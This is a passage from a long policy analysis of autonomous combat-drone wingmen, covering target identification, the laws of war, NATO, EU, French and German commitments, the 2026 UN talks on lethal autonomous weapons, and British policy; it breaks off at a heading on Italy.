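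People on the ground or at sea fired all these missiles, and supporters of wingmen can argue that an aircraft would have gone closer and looked. A closer look helps only if whoever decides whether to fire acts on what they see. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot flew near Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Sakhalin, and shot it down, killing 269 people. He later said he had seen two rows of windows and known it was a civilian type of aircraft.

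The cases also weaken the premise about clutter. The crews that shot down the Iranian and Ukrainian airliners could track them. An empty sky makes an object easier to detect and follow, but crews still have to identify it.

Software could have helped in at least two of these cases. A program that matched civil transponder codes with departures might have identified Iran Air 655 as a civilian aircraft. Flight 752 was also transmitting its position, and comparing that with the launcher's own track could have exposed the radar's misalignment. Both cases support using software to block shots, even when a human approves every target. But if the same software had been choosing targets using the misaligned radar, it could have made the same mistake as the crew.

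Airliners are rarer than civilian vehicles, but attacking one by mistake kills far more people. Suppose software wrongly attacks one in 10,000 airliners, each carrying 200 people, and one in 100 civilian pickup trucks, each carrying two. Each airliner or truck it examines then adds an average of 0.02 deaths, so the error rate in the air has to be 100 times lower to keep the average the same. If 160 airliners passed through in a day, the chance of shooting one down would still be 1.6%.

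### How far an aircraft reveals its status

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates objects that are military by nature, such as warships, from those that become targets through their use. A fighter belongs in the first group and a pickup truck carrying ammunition in the second. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that standard target profiles are ill-suited to the second group, because the status of these objects depends on context. This distinction supports the argument for air combat, as long as the software can recognise the fighter.

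Speed is a poor way to tell airliners from enemy aircraft. Airliners cruise at around 250 metres per second, and fighters often do the same to save fuel. The E-7A radar aircraft whose crew authorised the Australian missile shot is a converted Boeing 737, so at cruising height it looks and flies much like an airliner. Wood's other marker, IFF, identifies only friends, so it can't separate an airliner from an enemy bomber.

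Allowing a wingman to attack only aircraft flying supersonically would protect airliners, since no supersonic airliner is in service. But the wingman would then have to ignore most military aircraft most of the time. It would also need to allow for the wind, because radar measures movement over the ground. In February 2024, a Boeing 787 with a strong tailwind crossed the Atlantic at up to 358 metres per second over the ground, faster than sound travels at that height, although its airspeed stayed subsonic.

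An aircraft correctly identified as a military type may still belong to a neutral country, and a neutral F-16 monitoring a war from nearby isn't a lawful target unless it takes part. Police and customs aircraft are state aircraft under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, but they aren't normally military objectives. Software that sorts tracks into "civil" and "state" therefore doesn't determine which aircraft may lawfully be attacked.

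Closing the airspace reduces the number of non-hostile aircraft that might appear, but an airliner that strays in is still a civilian object. Baykar's designated airspace therefore can't lawfully be a zone where the software may attack whatever it finds. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from the Lieber Institute, a legal centre at West Point, notes that Additional Protocol I also restricts attacks when there is doubt about an object's status. An unidentified aircraft that could be an airliner would raise such doubt.

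### What falls to the ground

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that a weapon designed to attack only equipment can still kill people when the debris lands on an inhabited area. If a falling jet endangered everyone in an area of 5,000 square metres, it would endanger an average of 0.25 people in countryside with 50 inhabitants per square kilometre, and 20 in a town with 4,000 per square kilometre. Over open sea, the number would be close to zero.

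Missiles that miss their targets also fall to the ground. In November 2022 a missile that Poland and NATO attributed to Ukrainian air defence killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. In September 2025, when Russian drones entered Poland, something hit a house in Wyryki but hurt nobody. A Polish minister said everything pointed to a missile from one of Poland's own aircraft.

How much of this risk a commander may accept depends on what the target threatens, as it does with a shot near an airliner. This is a proportionality judgement much like those that make ground attacks difficult. A wingman could estimate the population under a projected crash site, perhaps better than a pilot could, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to those people the target justified.

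### Crews who bail out or surrender

Article 42 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress. If they land in enemy-controlled territory, the enemy must give them a chance to surrender before attacking them, unless they are clearly committing a hostile act. The article does not protect paratroopers. In November 2015, after Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24, fighters on the ground in Syria killed its pilot as he descended by parachute.

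A wingman that attacks only fast aircraft is unlikely to target a person under a parachute. The greater danger is that it fires a second missile at a crippled jet before the crew can eject. The crew of a two-seat jet may need several seconds to get out, and the software may detect only that the target is still flying. Article 42 doesn't protect the aircraft, so a second shot isn't automatically unlawful. But if the jet is clearly beyond recovery, shooting again may kill the crew for no military gain. A rule could make the wingman wait for an assessment after each hit, though this would sometimes let a damaged enemy aircraft escape.

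Surrender is harder to recognise. Wood rightly argues that the law requires a clear expression of surrender, so a machine needn't infer anyone's intentions. His example of a signal for aircraft, waggling the wings, is doubtful because air forces have no single agreed signal, and under civil interception rules the same movement means that the aircraft will follow the interceptor. Wood also expects a surrender to involve giving up the ability to fight, which a soldier can do by dropping a rifle, but a fighter still has its missiles after waggling its wings.

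Distance also matters under Article 41, which tests whether the attacker should have recognised the surrender in the circumstances. A pilot who fires from 60 km can't see a jet lower its landing gear, and may not have had to recognise the surrender. Wood applies the same reasoning to machines, so that a weapon's distance and sensors affect its user's legal duty. On that view, sending wingman A forward increases that duty, because its camera may show the lowered landing gear. If wingman B fires without using that picture, the commander has a weaker excuse than a pilot with no wingman.

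### Air policing in peacetime

European fighters regularly take off to check airliners that have stopped answering the radio and Russian military aircraft near NATO airspace. NATO and Russia are not at war, so even a correctly identified Russian fighter isn't a target. In September 2025, Estonia said three Russian MiG-31s had spent about 12 minutes in its airspace. Italian F-35s responded, and nobody fired. In 2015, however, Türkiye shot down a Russian Su-24 that it said had been in its airspace for 17 seconds.

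Both cases involved fast military jets with no airliner in the way, so they meet nearly every premise of the argument. But they are among the worst cases for a machine to decide, because the main question was whether shooting was worth the risk of war.

After the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007, states added an article to the Chicago Convention that requires them to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Germany later passed a law that let its defence minister order the shooting down of an airliner that hijackers were using as a weapon. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006, partly because the law treated the innocent people on board as mere objects. Better identification wouldn't have changed the ruling, because the minister would already have known that the aircraft was a hijacked airliner.

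### Speed as a reason to automate

The airliner cases also show a problem with the argument from speed. The captain of the Vincennes had under four minutes only because he believed that the airliner was about to attack. It wasn't, so he could have waited without any risk from it. Software that made the same identification error would calculate the same false deadline and be more likely to fire before it passed.

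Anderson and colleagues argue more convincingly that a faster attack leaves less time for civilians to arrive after someone has identified the target. But their example involves ground targets in Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow to hit mobile vehicles accurately in a town full of civilians. Speed can therefore be a reason to automate attacks on ground targets as well as air-to-air combat.

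Wingmen might also reduce the time pressure. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan argues that a wingman that draws fire and extends the range of the team's sensors could give the pilot more seconds to verify a target or cancel an attack. He adds that the law would then require more of the pilot, because more information would be reasonably available. If he is right, an air force whose wingmen give pilots more time can't cite a lack of time as its reason for leaving pilots out of the decision.

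### Attacks on the ground

The hardest ground targets are vehicles among civilians. Britain kept a human guiding Brimstone because the missile's radar couldn't distinguish an insurgent's pickup truck from a farmer's. People can also walk out of a building, or a bus can pull up behind the truck, before the weapon arrives. Khachatryan lists the sudden presence of civilians among the unexpected events that most often lead to unlawful strikes.

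A hypothetical case from Wood shows that much of the judgement does not depend on recognition. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, and the office building next door holds a few dozen more during working hours. Wood supposes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can bomb the command centre or send an armed drone, which would mistake three to five civilians for soldiers because it confuses mops with rifles. Wood concludes that the attacker should use the drone because it would kill fewer people.

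His conclusion follows from his numbers, but a human had to supply the most important one, because no sensor can measure whether 20 deaths are acceptable. The building also stays in one place, which targets in air combat rarely do, so planners can watch it for a week, ask a lawyer and attack at night when the offices are empty.

DeSon treats planned ground attacks, immediate ground attacks and air-to-air attacks as three separate problems. A planned strike on a runway or an ammunition bunker may need less judgement in flight than either of the others, but it still depends on locating the target correctly. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had the correct street address of a Yugoslav military agency but used a flawed method to locate it, and their databases still showed the embassy at its old site. They had plenty of time,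 but checking one outdated database against another didn't reveal the mistake.

An air-defence radar that is transmitting may be the easiest target to assess. Its signal can reveal its type from a long way off, and if the site is fixed, planners can check for houses nearby and confirm that the radar isn't civil or friendly. By contrast, the unknown aircraft in the Eurofighter example might be a fighter, a neutral patrol aircraft or an airliner with a broken transponder, and someone has to find out within minutes.

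| | Enemy fighter over closed sea | Unknown jet near an airway | Fixed air-defence radar, transmitting | Pickup truck in a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Often possible from type and origin | Difficult, since airliners fly at similar speeds | Usually clear from the signal | Depends on who is using it |
| Civilian presence | Rare | Frequent, with hundreds of people per aircraft | Can be checked beforehand | Constant |
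| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Minutes, more if a fighter can fly alongside | Hours or days | Seconds to hours |
| Reversibility: what is lost by calling off the attack | The fighter may escape or shoot first | Little, unless it is attacking | Little, unless it is guiding missiles at aircraft | The truck may disappear |
| Legal judgement needed | Little in wartime, unless the crew surrenders | Status, neutrality and the danger below | Mainly the risk to people nearby | Status and proportionality, just before the strike |

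### Whether "air" is the right category

The fighter over closed sea is more like the radar than like the jet near the airway. In both of the easier cases, a sensor can recognise the target as military by nature, and someone has good reason to believe that no civilians are close by. These two features are most of the reason to think automation would be safe. Wartime also matters, because outside it even a perfectly identified fighter usually may not be attacked. Speed explains why an air force wants automation, but adds little to the case for its safety.

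Whether a target is in the air is therefore only a rough guide to the risk to civilians. It works fairly well over sea that airliners have left, but badly near an airway, over a town or on a peacetime patrol. The ICRC would instead limit autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and situation, and would allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It reports that militaries already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and typically under supervision. Its examples do not include crewed aircraft, so using autonomous weapons against them would go beyond the practice it describes, even over sea clear of airliners.

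An "air only" rule still has some merit as an outer limit on the targets a wingman may choose. Pilots can remember it, allies can understand it, and it rules out attacking a pickup truck in a town without requiring a definition of "town". But if a government made it the only rule, a wingman could choose targets beside an airway but couldn't attack a radar in an empty desert.

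## What NATO, the EU, Germany and France have committed to

The commitments made by NATO, the EU, France and Germany mostly concern how much control a human keeps over a weapon. Nearly all are political promises or expert advice. The main exception is a legally binding EU funding rule, which only limits what the EU may pay for. None of the four has adopted an "air only" rule for machines that choose targets.

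### NATO's six principles

In October 2021, NATO's defence ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy, which includes six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The allies committed to applying these principles to the AI they develop or consider deploying. But the strategy isn't a treaty, and NATO can't penalise an ally that ignores it.

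None of the principles requires a human to approve each target. Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also calls for "appropriate" human judgement, but neither text specifies how much is appropriate. A commander who signs a half-hour patrol order and a pilot who approves one target aircraft at a time could both claim to have met that standard.

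Governability is more demanding because it requires a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If wingman B keeps following the patrol order after its link fails, no human can deactivate it. The principle doesn't specify who or what must intervene, so the wingman's makers could argue that an onboard monitoring program would do so instead, but that program would have to recognise the fault by itself.

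Reliability may be the most useful principle for a buyer because testers can check it. It requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and tests within them, so successful tests over open sea would not justify using the system to patrol beside an airway.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly in response to generative AI. It kept the six principles and put more weight on adopting AI quickly and testing it across the alliance. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work in 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI. The allies have not agreed on whether a human has to approve each shot, so a certificate could show that a wingman's software is reliable and traceable but could not settle that question.

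### What the EU will not pay for

Article 10(6) of the regulation that set up the European Defence Fund (2021/697) bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out strikes against humans. It still allows funding for early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. The fund has almost €8 billion for defence research and development between 2021 and 2027.

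The word "possibility" matters if wingman B can follow the patrol order but also has a mode in which the crew approves each target. Meaningful human control is then possible even when the crew doesn't use that mode, so a company could argue that the fund may pay for both modes. The European Commission, which runs the fund, might reply that control must be possible in every mode in which the weapon attacks people. The regulation doesn't settle this or define meaningful human control.

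It is also unclear whether "strikes against humans" includes strikes on crewed aircraft. If the phrase is read to exclude them, the EU could fund a wingman that shoots down crewed jets without any human control. The word "materiel" in the American exemptions is similarly unclear when the target is a crewed aircraft.

The exception for defensive countermeasures fits decoys, jammers and interceptors well, but not return fire at an aircraft 40 km away, because such a shot doesn't stop the incoming missile.

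The rule covers only EU grants. European governments pay for their combat aircraft mainly from national budgets, so France could develop an excluded weapon with its own money. The fund does support related work, including EICACS, a project led by the French manufacturer Dassault on common standards for collaborative air combat. Applicants must assess the ethics of their own proposals, and the Commission then screens them.

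An EU scheme for joint arms purchases, adopted in 2023, excluded the same weapons in similar wording. The fund's current rules run only through 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed moving defence support into a larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028. The exclusion will continue only if lawmakers write it into the new rules.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sold wingman B's image-recognition software to a police force, the Act could cover the police version but not the military one. In 2018 the European Parliament called for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, but its resolution has no legal force.

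### France's two categories

In an April 2021 opinion, the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised France not to develop or use fully autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that can change their own operating rules, particularly on engaging targets, beyond the framework their users set, and that can act without a human commander assessing the situation.

It accepted partly autonomous weapons. A commander who has assessed the situation may assign them tasks that include identifying, classifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. The weapons also need safeguards against failure, misuse and commanders who neglect their duty to assess the situation. The opinion doesn't bind the government, but France has drawn on the distinction in its policy.

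The patrol order is permitted under the committee's position because people set its limits and wingman B can't change them. If learning software lowered the confidence threshold from 95% to 90% because it had missed several enemies, the wingman would start to resemble the weapon the committee rejects. The committee didn't specify how recent the commander's assessment must be, so its position doesn't settle whether 30 minutes is too long.

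Critics can fairly object that France has rejected a weapon hardly any commander would want, since an officer gains little from a machine that rewrites its orders. The best defence of the French position is that the restrictions that matter are its conditions on partly autonomous weapons, which require a human assessment and a limited mission.

France has not yet won international agreement to its position. The December 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have had states ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The version agreed in September 2026 has no such limit. France's delegate listed the subject among the gaps that experts still had to discuss, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*,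 an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that month. He said that negotiations on an instrument could come next, but France would work with others on any mandate that could win consensus.

### Germany and the FCAS Forum

German policy rests on government statements. The 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons outside human control and called for a worldwide ban. The 2021 agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely" outside human control. Both coalitions have since left office, and coalition agreements bind their signatories only politically.

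The added word "completely" makes a difference for wingman B. Under the patrol order, it selects and attacks aircraft by itself, but people chose the conditions and can cancel the order while the link works. A government could argue that the wingman is therefore not completely outside human control, or that it is, because nobody can intervene once the link fails.

Germany's recent diplomacy has supported international rules without setting a firm condition. In September 2025, Germany, France and Italy were among 39 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which a Brazilian diplomat delivered on their behalf. A year later the German delegate called the weaker agreed text an excellent result, given how far apart the states had been. According to the United Nations transcript,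 the delegate looked forward to work on "a meaningful instrument" but did not say whether it should be binding.

The most practical attempt to build human control into a combat aircraft has also come from Germany. In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German institute that researches communication and human-machine systems, set up a forum on the responsible use of new technologies in the Future Combat Air System. It brings engineers together with officials, officers and ethicists.

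Members of the forum applied an EU checklist for trustworthy AI to software that detects, recognises and identifies targets. Developers use the checklist to assess, among other things, whether a user can override the system and whether the training data suits the task. FKIE researchers also worked on a demonstrator in which a user looks for air-defence vehicles with the help of AI target recognition. The aim was to explore what a person needs to see before accepting the software's proposal.

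This kind of work matters because engineers can test a promise that "a human keeps control" only once it is broken into measurable requirements, for example that a cancellation reaches the wingman within two seconds, or that pilots in a simulator catch nine in ten inserted errors. If the forum's ideas enter a contract as requirements like these, an air force can reject an aircraft that fails to meet them.

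The forum can only recommend, and Airbus has a commercial interest in requirements it can meet. The Franco-German fighter project for which the forum was designing ended in June 2026. The forum's work could still shape the combat cloud or the wingmen that Airbus wants to sell to Germany, but only if the defence ministry asks for it.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as the United Nations (2025) restates the mandate. The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026 according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon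 Systems* (2026), is not binding.

The definition matters most for wingmen. The December draft covered a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The system still fell within the definition if an operator had set the target's parameters. On the last day of the talks, the chair put his understanding of the final version on record, and a United Nations transcript of that session gives the details. The test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

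The definition distinguishes a class of targets from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that people have picked out. A system that chooses for itself among objects in a class still meets the definition.

On this reading, the patrol order makes wingman B a lethal autonomous weapon. Because the test is about capability, a wingman whose software can follow such an order seems to stay inside the definition even when the pilot approves every target. But under the American directive, the same drone can change category when its operating procedure changes. The other elements apply to any weapon inside the definition, but falling inside it doesn't make a weapon illegal.

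The definition's wording was disputed until the end. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean participant's account, reports that the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria and others wanted "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group of targets". Pakistan feared that a "specific group" could mean everyone who matched a profile, such as people in uniform or carrying a weapon. A machine could then choose whom to attack without counting as autonomous.

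The group kept the wording that Pakistan opposed. The chair answered Pakistan's objection in an oral statement, which a later negotiator may ignore. Colombia evidently saw this risk, since it asked that future work build on the chair's interpretation as well as the report.

### Whether control can come before the attack

The experts also moved towards accepting approval in advance. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". In September 2026 Italy's delegate described the agreed text as recognising direct or indirect human control. That seems to allow the patrol order, though it doesn't make every patrol order lawful.

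Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence that makes this less permissive. Under it, humans must judge which measures the law of armed conflict requires and carry them out, whatever form control takes. For the patrol order, someone would have to decide that the 10 km margin around airliners was needed and sufficient, and make sure the wingman could apply it. The sentence doesn't require anyone to look at the particular fighter before the missile is launched.

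OhmyNews reports that the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgment and control". Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply merely by fitting a technical safeguard. The American wording prevailed. The sentence from Ireland and Norway addresses much of Egypt's objection, because it requires a person to decide whether the safeguard is enough.

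Türkiye, which has tested the Kızılelma wingman, read the text more broadly. Its delegate said that the text did not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised earlier, and that it did not require constant direct control. The chair agreed to record the statement, which doesn't mean that the other states share Türkiye's view. If they do, the text permits a wingman to fire automatically to defend the team, but the Turkish statement didn't distinguish between intercepting a missile and firing at the crew that launched it.

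### What the states left out

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The provisions lost their references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records why the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" could have weakened duties that states already have.

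In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC pointed out that the July draft no longer restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature. It asked the group to restore that limit and to add a ban on weapons that target people.

| Provision missing from the agreed text | What it would have meant for wingman B |
|---|---|
| Predictability and traceability | Its makers would have had to show how it would behave and allow investigators to reconstruct why it fired |
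| No significant change by the system to its mission parameters | Its software could not have lowered the confidence threshold during a patrol |
| Only targets that are military by nature | It could have attacked enemy fighters, but not a pickup truck carrying ammunition |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that can't comply with the law | No effect, unless the wingman could not be used lawfully at all |

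The ban on targeting people would have had less effect on air combat than it appears to. The ICRC's proposed wording covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The target profile in the patrol order represents an aircraft, so even under that wording a wingman might attack a crewed fighter that no human had chosen as a target.

Under the December draft, states should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system could make by itself, which are nearly the same limits as in the patrol order. Panama complained in September that the agreed report was missing some of the practical guidance on human control, so the report may not include all the draft's limits.

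### The two-year task

The convention's Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Seven states, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, relaying Reuters. Around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

The compromise gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that 163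 states had supported in a UN committee the month before.

Only states can join the convention, so the EU takes part as an observer. It has long maintained that humans must make decisions about lethal force and remain accountable for them. Its members agree on this but not on how hard to push for negotiations. Fourteen of the 27 joined the Brazilian statement in 2025. In September 2026, Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve anything and that states should start negotiating, while France and Germany were more flexible about the mandate.

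The United States praised the agreed elements and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and smaller groups for legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about their practice. This approach could produce better definitions, and American officials are right that the experts had run out of time on several subjects. It would also leave American forces free to develop wingmen for years while the experts worked.

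Russia's position is further from the European one. Its delegate said that existing law fully applied, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. At the conference, Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

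The experts' two years end in late 2028, and a protocol would then bind only the states that joined it. The current contract for the British, Italian and Japanese fighter ends around the start of 2028, and Airbus hopes to deliver a combat-ready Valkyrie by 2029. Designers will probably have to decide how a wingman gets permission to fire before they know what the instrument requires.

### Four designs against the texts

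In the table, "permits" means that a design is acceptable on the ordinary reading of a text, and "silent" means that the text doesn't address it. All four designs must also comply with the law of armed conflict. Defensive firing includes firing interceptors at missiles and returning fire at the aircraft that launched them.

| Text | Is it binding? | Per-target approval | Advance approval (the patrol order) | Selection by the missile | Defensive firing |
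|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles | Politically | Permits | Silent, but requires a way to stop the system | Silent | Silent |
| European Defence Fund rule | Legally, for EU grants | Permits | Permits if human control is possible; otherwise unclear for crewed targets | Unclear for crewed vehicles | Permits interceptors; unclear on return fire |
| EU AI Act | Legally, but not for military use | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
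| French committee's opinion | No | Permits | Permits within limits | Permits within limits | Permits within limits |
| German coalition statements | Politically | Permits | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| UN elements, September 2026 | No | Permits | Appears to permit, with human judgement about safeguards | Appears to permit, on the same condition | Silent; Türkiye reads them as permitting it |

None of these texts flatly forbids any of the four designs, but some versions would face obstacles. France's committee would reject a wingman that could widen its own patrol order. The EU could not fund a weapon that hunted infantry with no possibility of human control. A wingman that no person or system could stop would be hard to reconcile with NATO's governability principle.

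The entries in the missile column depend on what the aircrew knows. The UN definition probably doesn't cover a Brimstone salvo fired at a group of tanks the pilot has approved as targets, but it does cover a missile that searches an area for any armoured vehicle. Under the European rule, the second kind of attack also raises the question of whether destroying a crewed tank is a strike against humans.

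A design in which a human approves each target is the only one that easily satisfies all of these commitments, but none of them requires it. Airbus and Helsing go further than the commitments require when they promise that a human will approve attacks.

### Whether the wording is too elastic

Critics say that governments have chosen words they can interpret loosely. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the November result a "watered-down mandate", and Austria warned two months earlier that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The table supports much of this criticism, because "appropriate", "meaningful", "completely" and "indirectly" each allow one government to require a pilot's approval for every missile and another to accept a half-hour order.

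Campaigners also blame the consensus rule. A Human Rights Watch official argues in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that some states have used it to obstruct progress. If every party has a veto, the parties will tend to agree on wording that the most reluctant of them can accept.

Governments have several replies. France reminded the other delegations that the September text wasn't a treaty and that they could refine it later. Britain's delegate said careful language was natural in a diplomatic forum, and lawyers and engineers could work out the principles elsewhere. The chair wanted a definition that would stay useful as technology changed. A rule that named today's sensors or control links could be out of date before a fighter due in 2035 enters service.

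Singapore made the strongest case for patience. It shared the aim of binding rules, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that can build and use these weapons. A treaty that only Austria, Ireland and New Zealand obeyed would not change how American, Russian or Turkish wingmen operate. But a treaty could still bind France, Germany and Italy if they joined, and those countries will help design the aircraft that Europe flies.

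These replies justify broad wording in a treaty better than in a national policy. Germany doesn't need Russian consent to explain what "completely" outside human control means. It could publish a few worked cases, including a patrol order over closed sea and a wingman that has lost its link, and state which it would allow. France could do the same to show how old a commander's assessment may be. Both might keep some operational limits secret, as air forces do with their identification criteria, but whether a human must approve each crewed target is a matter of policy, and an enemy could hardly exploit knowing it.

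## Britain, Italy and Japan as partners in one fighter programme

Britain, Italy and Japan want to fly the same fighter from 2035, but each has its own policy on how a weapon may choose a target. All three reject weapons that work without any human involvement. They have said much less about what counts as involvement, and none appears to have published a rule that a human must approve every target.

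### British policy up to 2025

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Forces News reported that the defence minister James Cartlidge repeated the phrase in Parliament in 2023 and said Britain did not rule out AI in weapons.

The 2022 statement allows people either to supervise a weapon in real time or to control it by setting its operating limits. It doesn't require someone to approve each shot. The patrol order fits the second option well, so British policy has in principle allowed pre-delegated approval since 2022. The statement doesn't specify which contexts call for which option. That flexibility is reasonable, but it gives Parliament few criteria for checking a particular wingman.

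A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapons. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and suggested one. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. Wingman B would therefore be fully autonomous while it followed the patrol order. The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use.

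The government replied in early 2024 that it didn't intend to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, because existing law already prohibited the behaviour that worried the committee. The law does forbid indiscriminate attacks, whatever carries them out. But without a definition, nobody can test whether a minister is right to say that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

The ministry's most detailed rules are in JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI from November 2024. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems and take the most serious ones to senior officials or ministers. For wingman B, someone would have to accept the risk of a wrong identification before the aircraft entered service, but the directive doesn't determine who approves a shot.

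In June 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential" as the forces used more AI-enabled weapons, according to Westminster Brief. That commitment does not settle whether a person must approve each target, because the law leaves the question open.

### The sentence that isn't in the Defence Investment Plan

Britain's rules on autonomous systems came under review in February 2026. Around the end of May, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were reconsidering whether humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, said there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required".

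Taken literally, that statement contradicts itself. Carns probably meant that a human would normally approve each target, but that commanders could switch this requirement off in exceptional circumstances.

The newspaper described the existing constraint as stricter than it is in the 2022 statement. Officials arguably don't need a new policy if they only want weapons to choose targets within limits that people have set. Making human involvement optional would go much further, because people wouldn't even have to set suitable limits.

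Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes an official who argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". This is a good reason to expect enemy aircraft to shoot quickly, but it doesn't show that an uncrewed British wingman would identify them correctly without a human.

The UK government launched its Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026. A few days later, MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), a post on a commercial aviation blog, reported that the plan contained a line about weapons that would make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. The post paraphrases the line without quoting it, and the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) contains no such sentence. The claim may come from a briefing or another news report, and it may correctly describe what some officials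 want, but the published text does not set out a plan for weapons that need no human approval for each strike.

The closest passages are about rules that don't exist yet. The plan promises "clear policy frameworks" for making AI dependable and using it responsibly. It also gives the new Uncrewed Systems Centre a leading role in regulating autonomous systems, to create a "regulatory pathway for defence innovation". This aim suggests officials see regulation partly as an obstacle to fielding such systems, though the pathway could also include firm limits.

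Other passages are unclear about the human role. The plan calls future British wingmen "autonomous fighter jets" without defining "autonomous". It also allocates £1.8 billion to a Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to connect "sensors, deciders, and effectors", but doesn't specify whether a decider must be human.

The plan gives more detail on the role of British wingmen, which are to carry extra missiles, extend the reach of the team's sensors and fly far ahead of the crewed aircraft. The ministry also expects them to help defend against air and missile attack in the 2030s. This last role may need different rules from the others because a cruise missile has no crew.

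The ministers who launched the plan have since been replaced, so others will approve the new frameworks. Dan Jarvis signed the plan's foreword as defence secretary, but by September Wes Streeting had replaced him and Andy Burnham had become prime minister, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), an update by the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

In November the head of the Royal Air Force said that machines must not replace responsibility. That statement is compatible with approving weapons release in advance as well as with approving each target, because an officer who signs a patrol order remains responsible for it.

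The same month, Overton (2026) criticised the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. If he is right, the ministry lacks the evidence to judge a change of policy, because it couldn't compare how many civilians were harmed with and without a human approving each target.

### Italy

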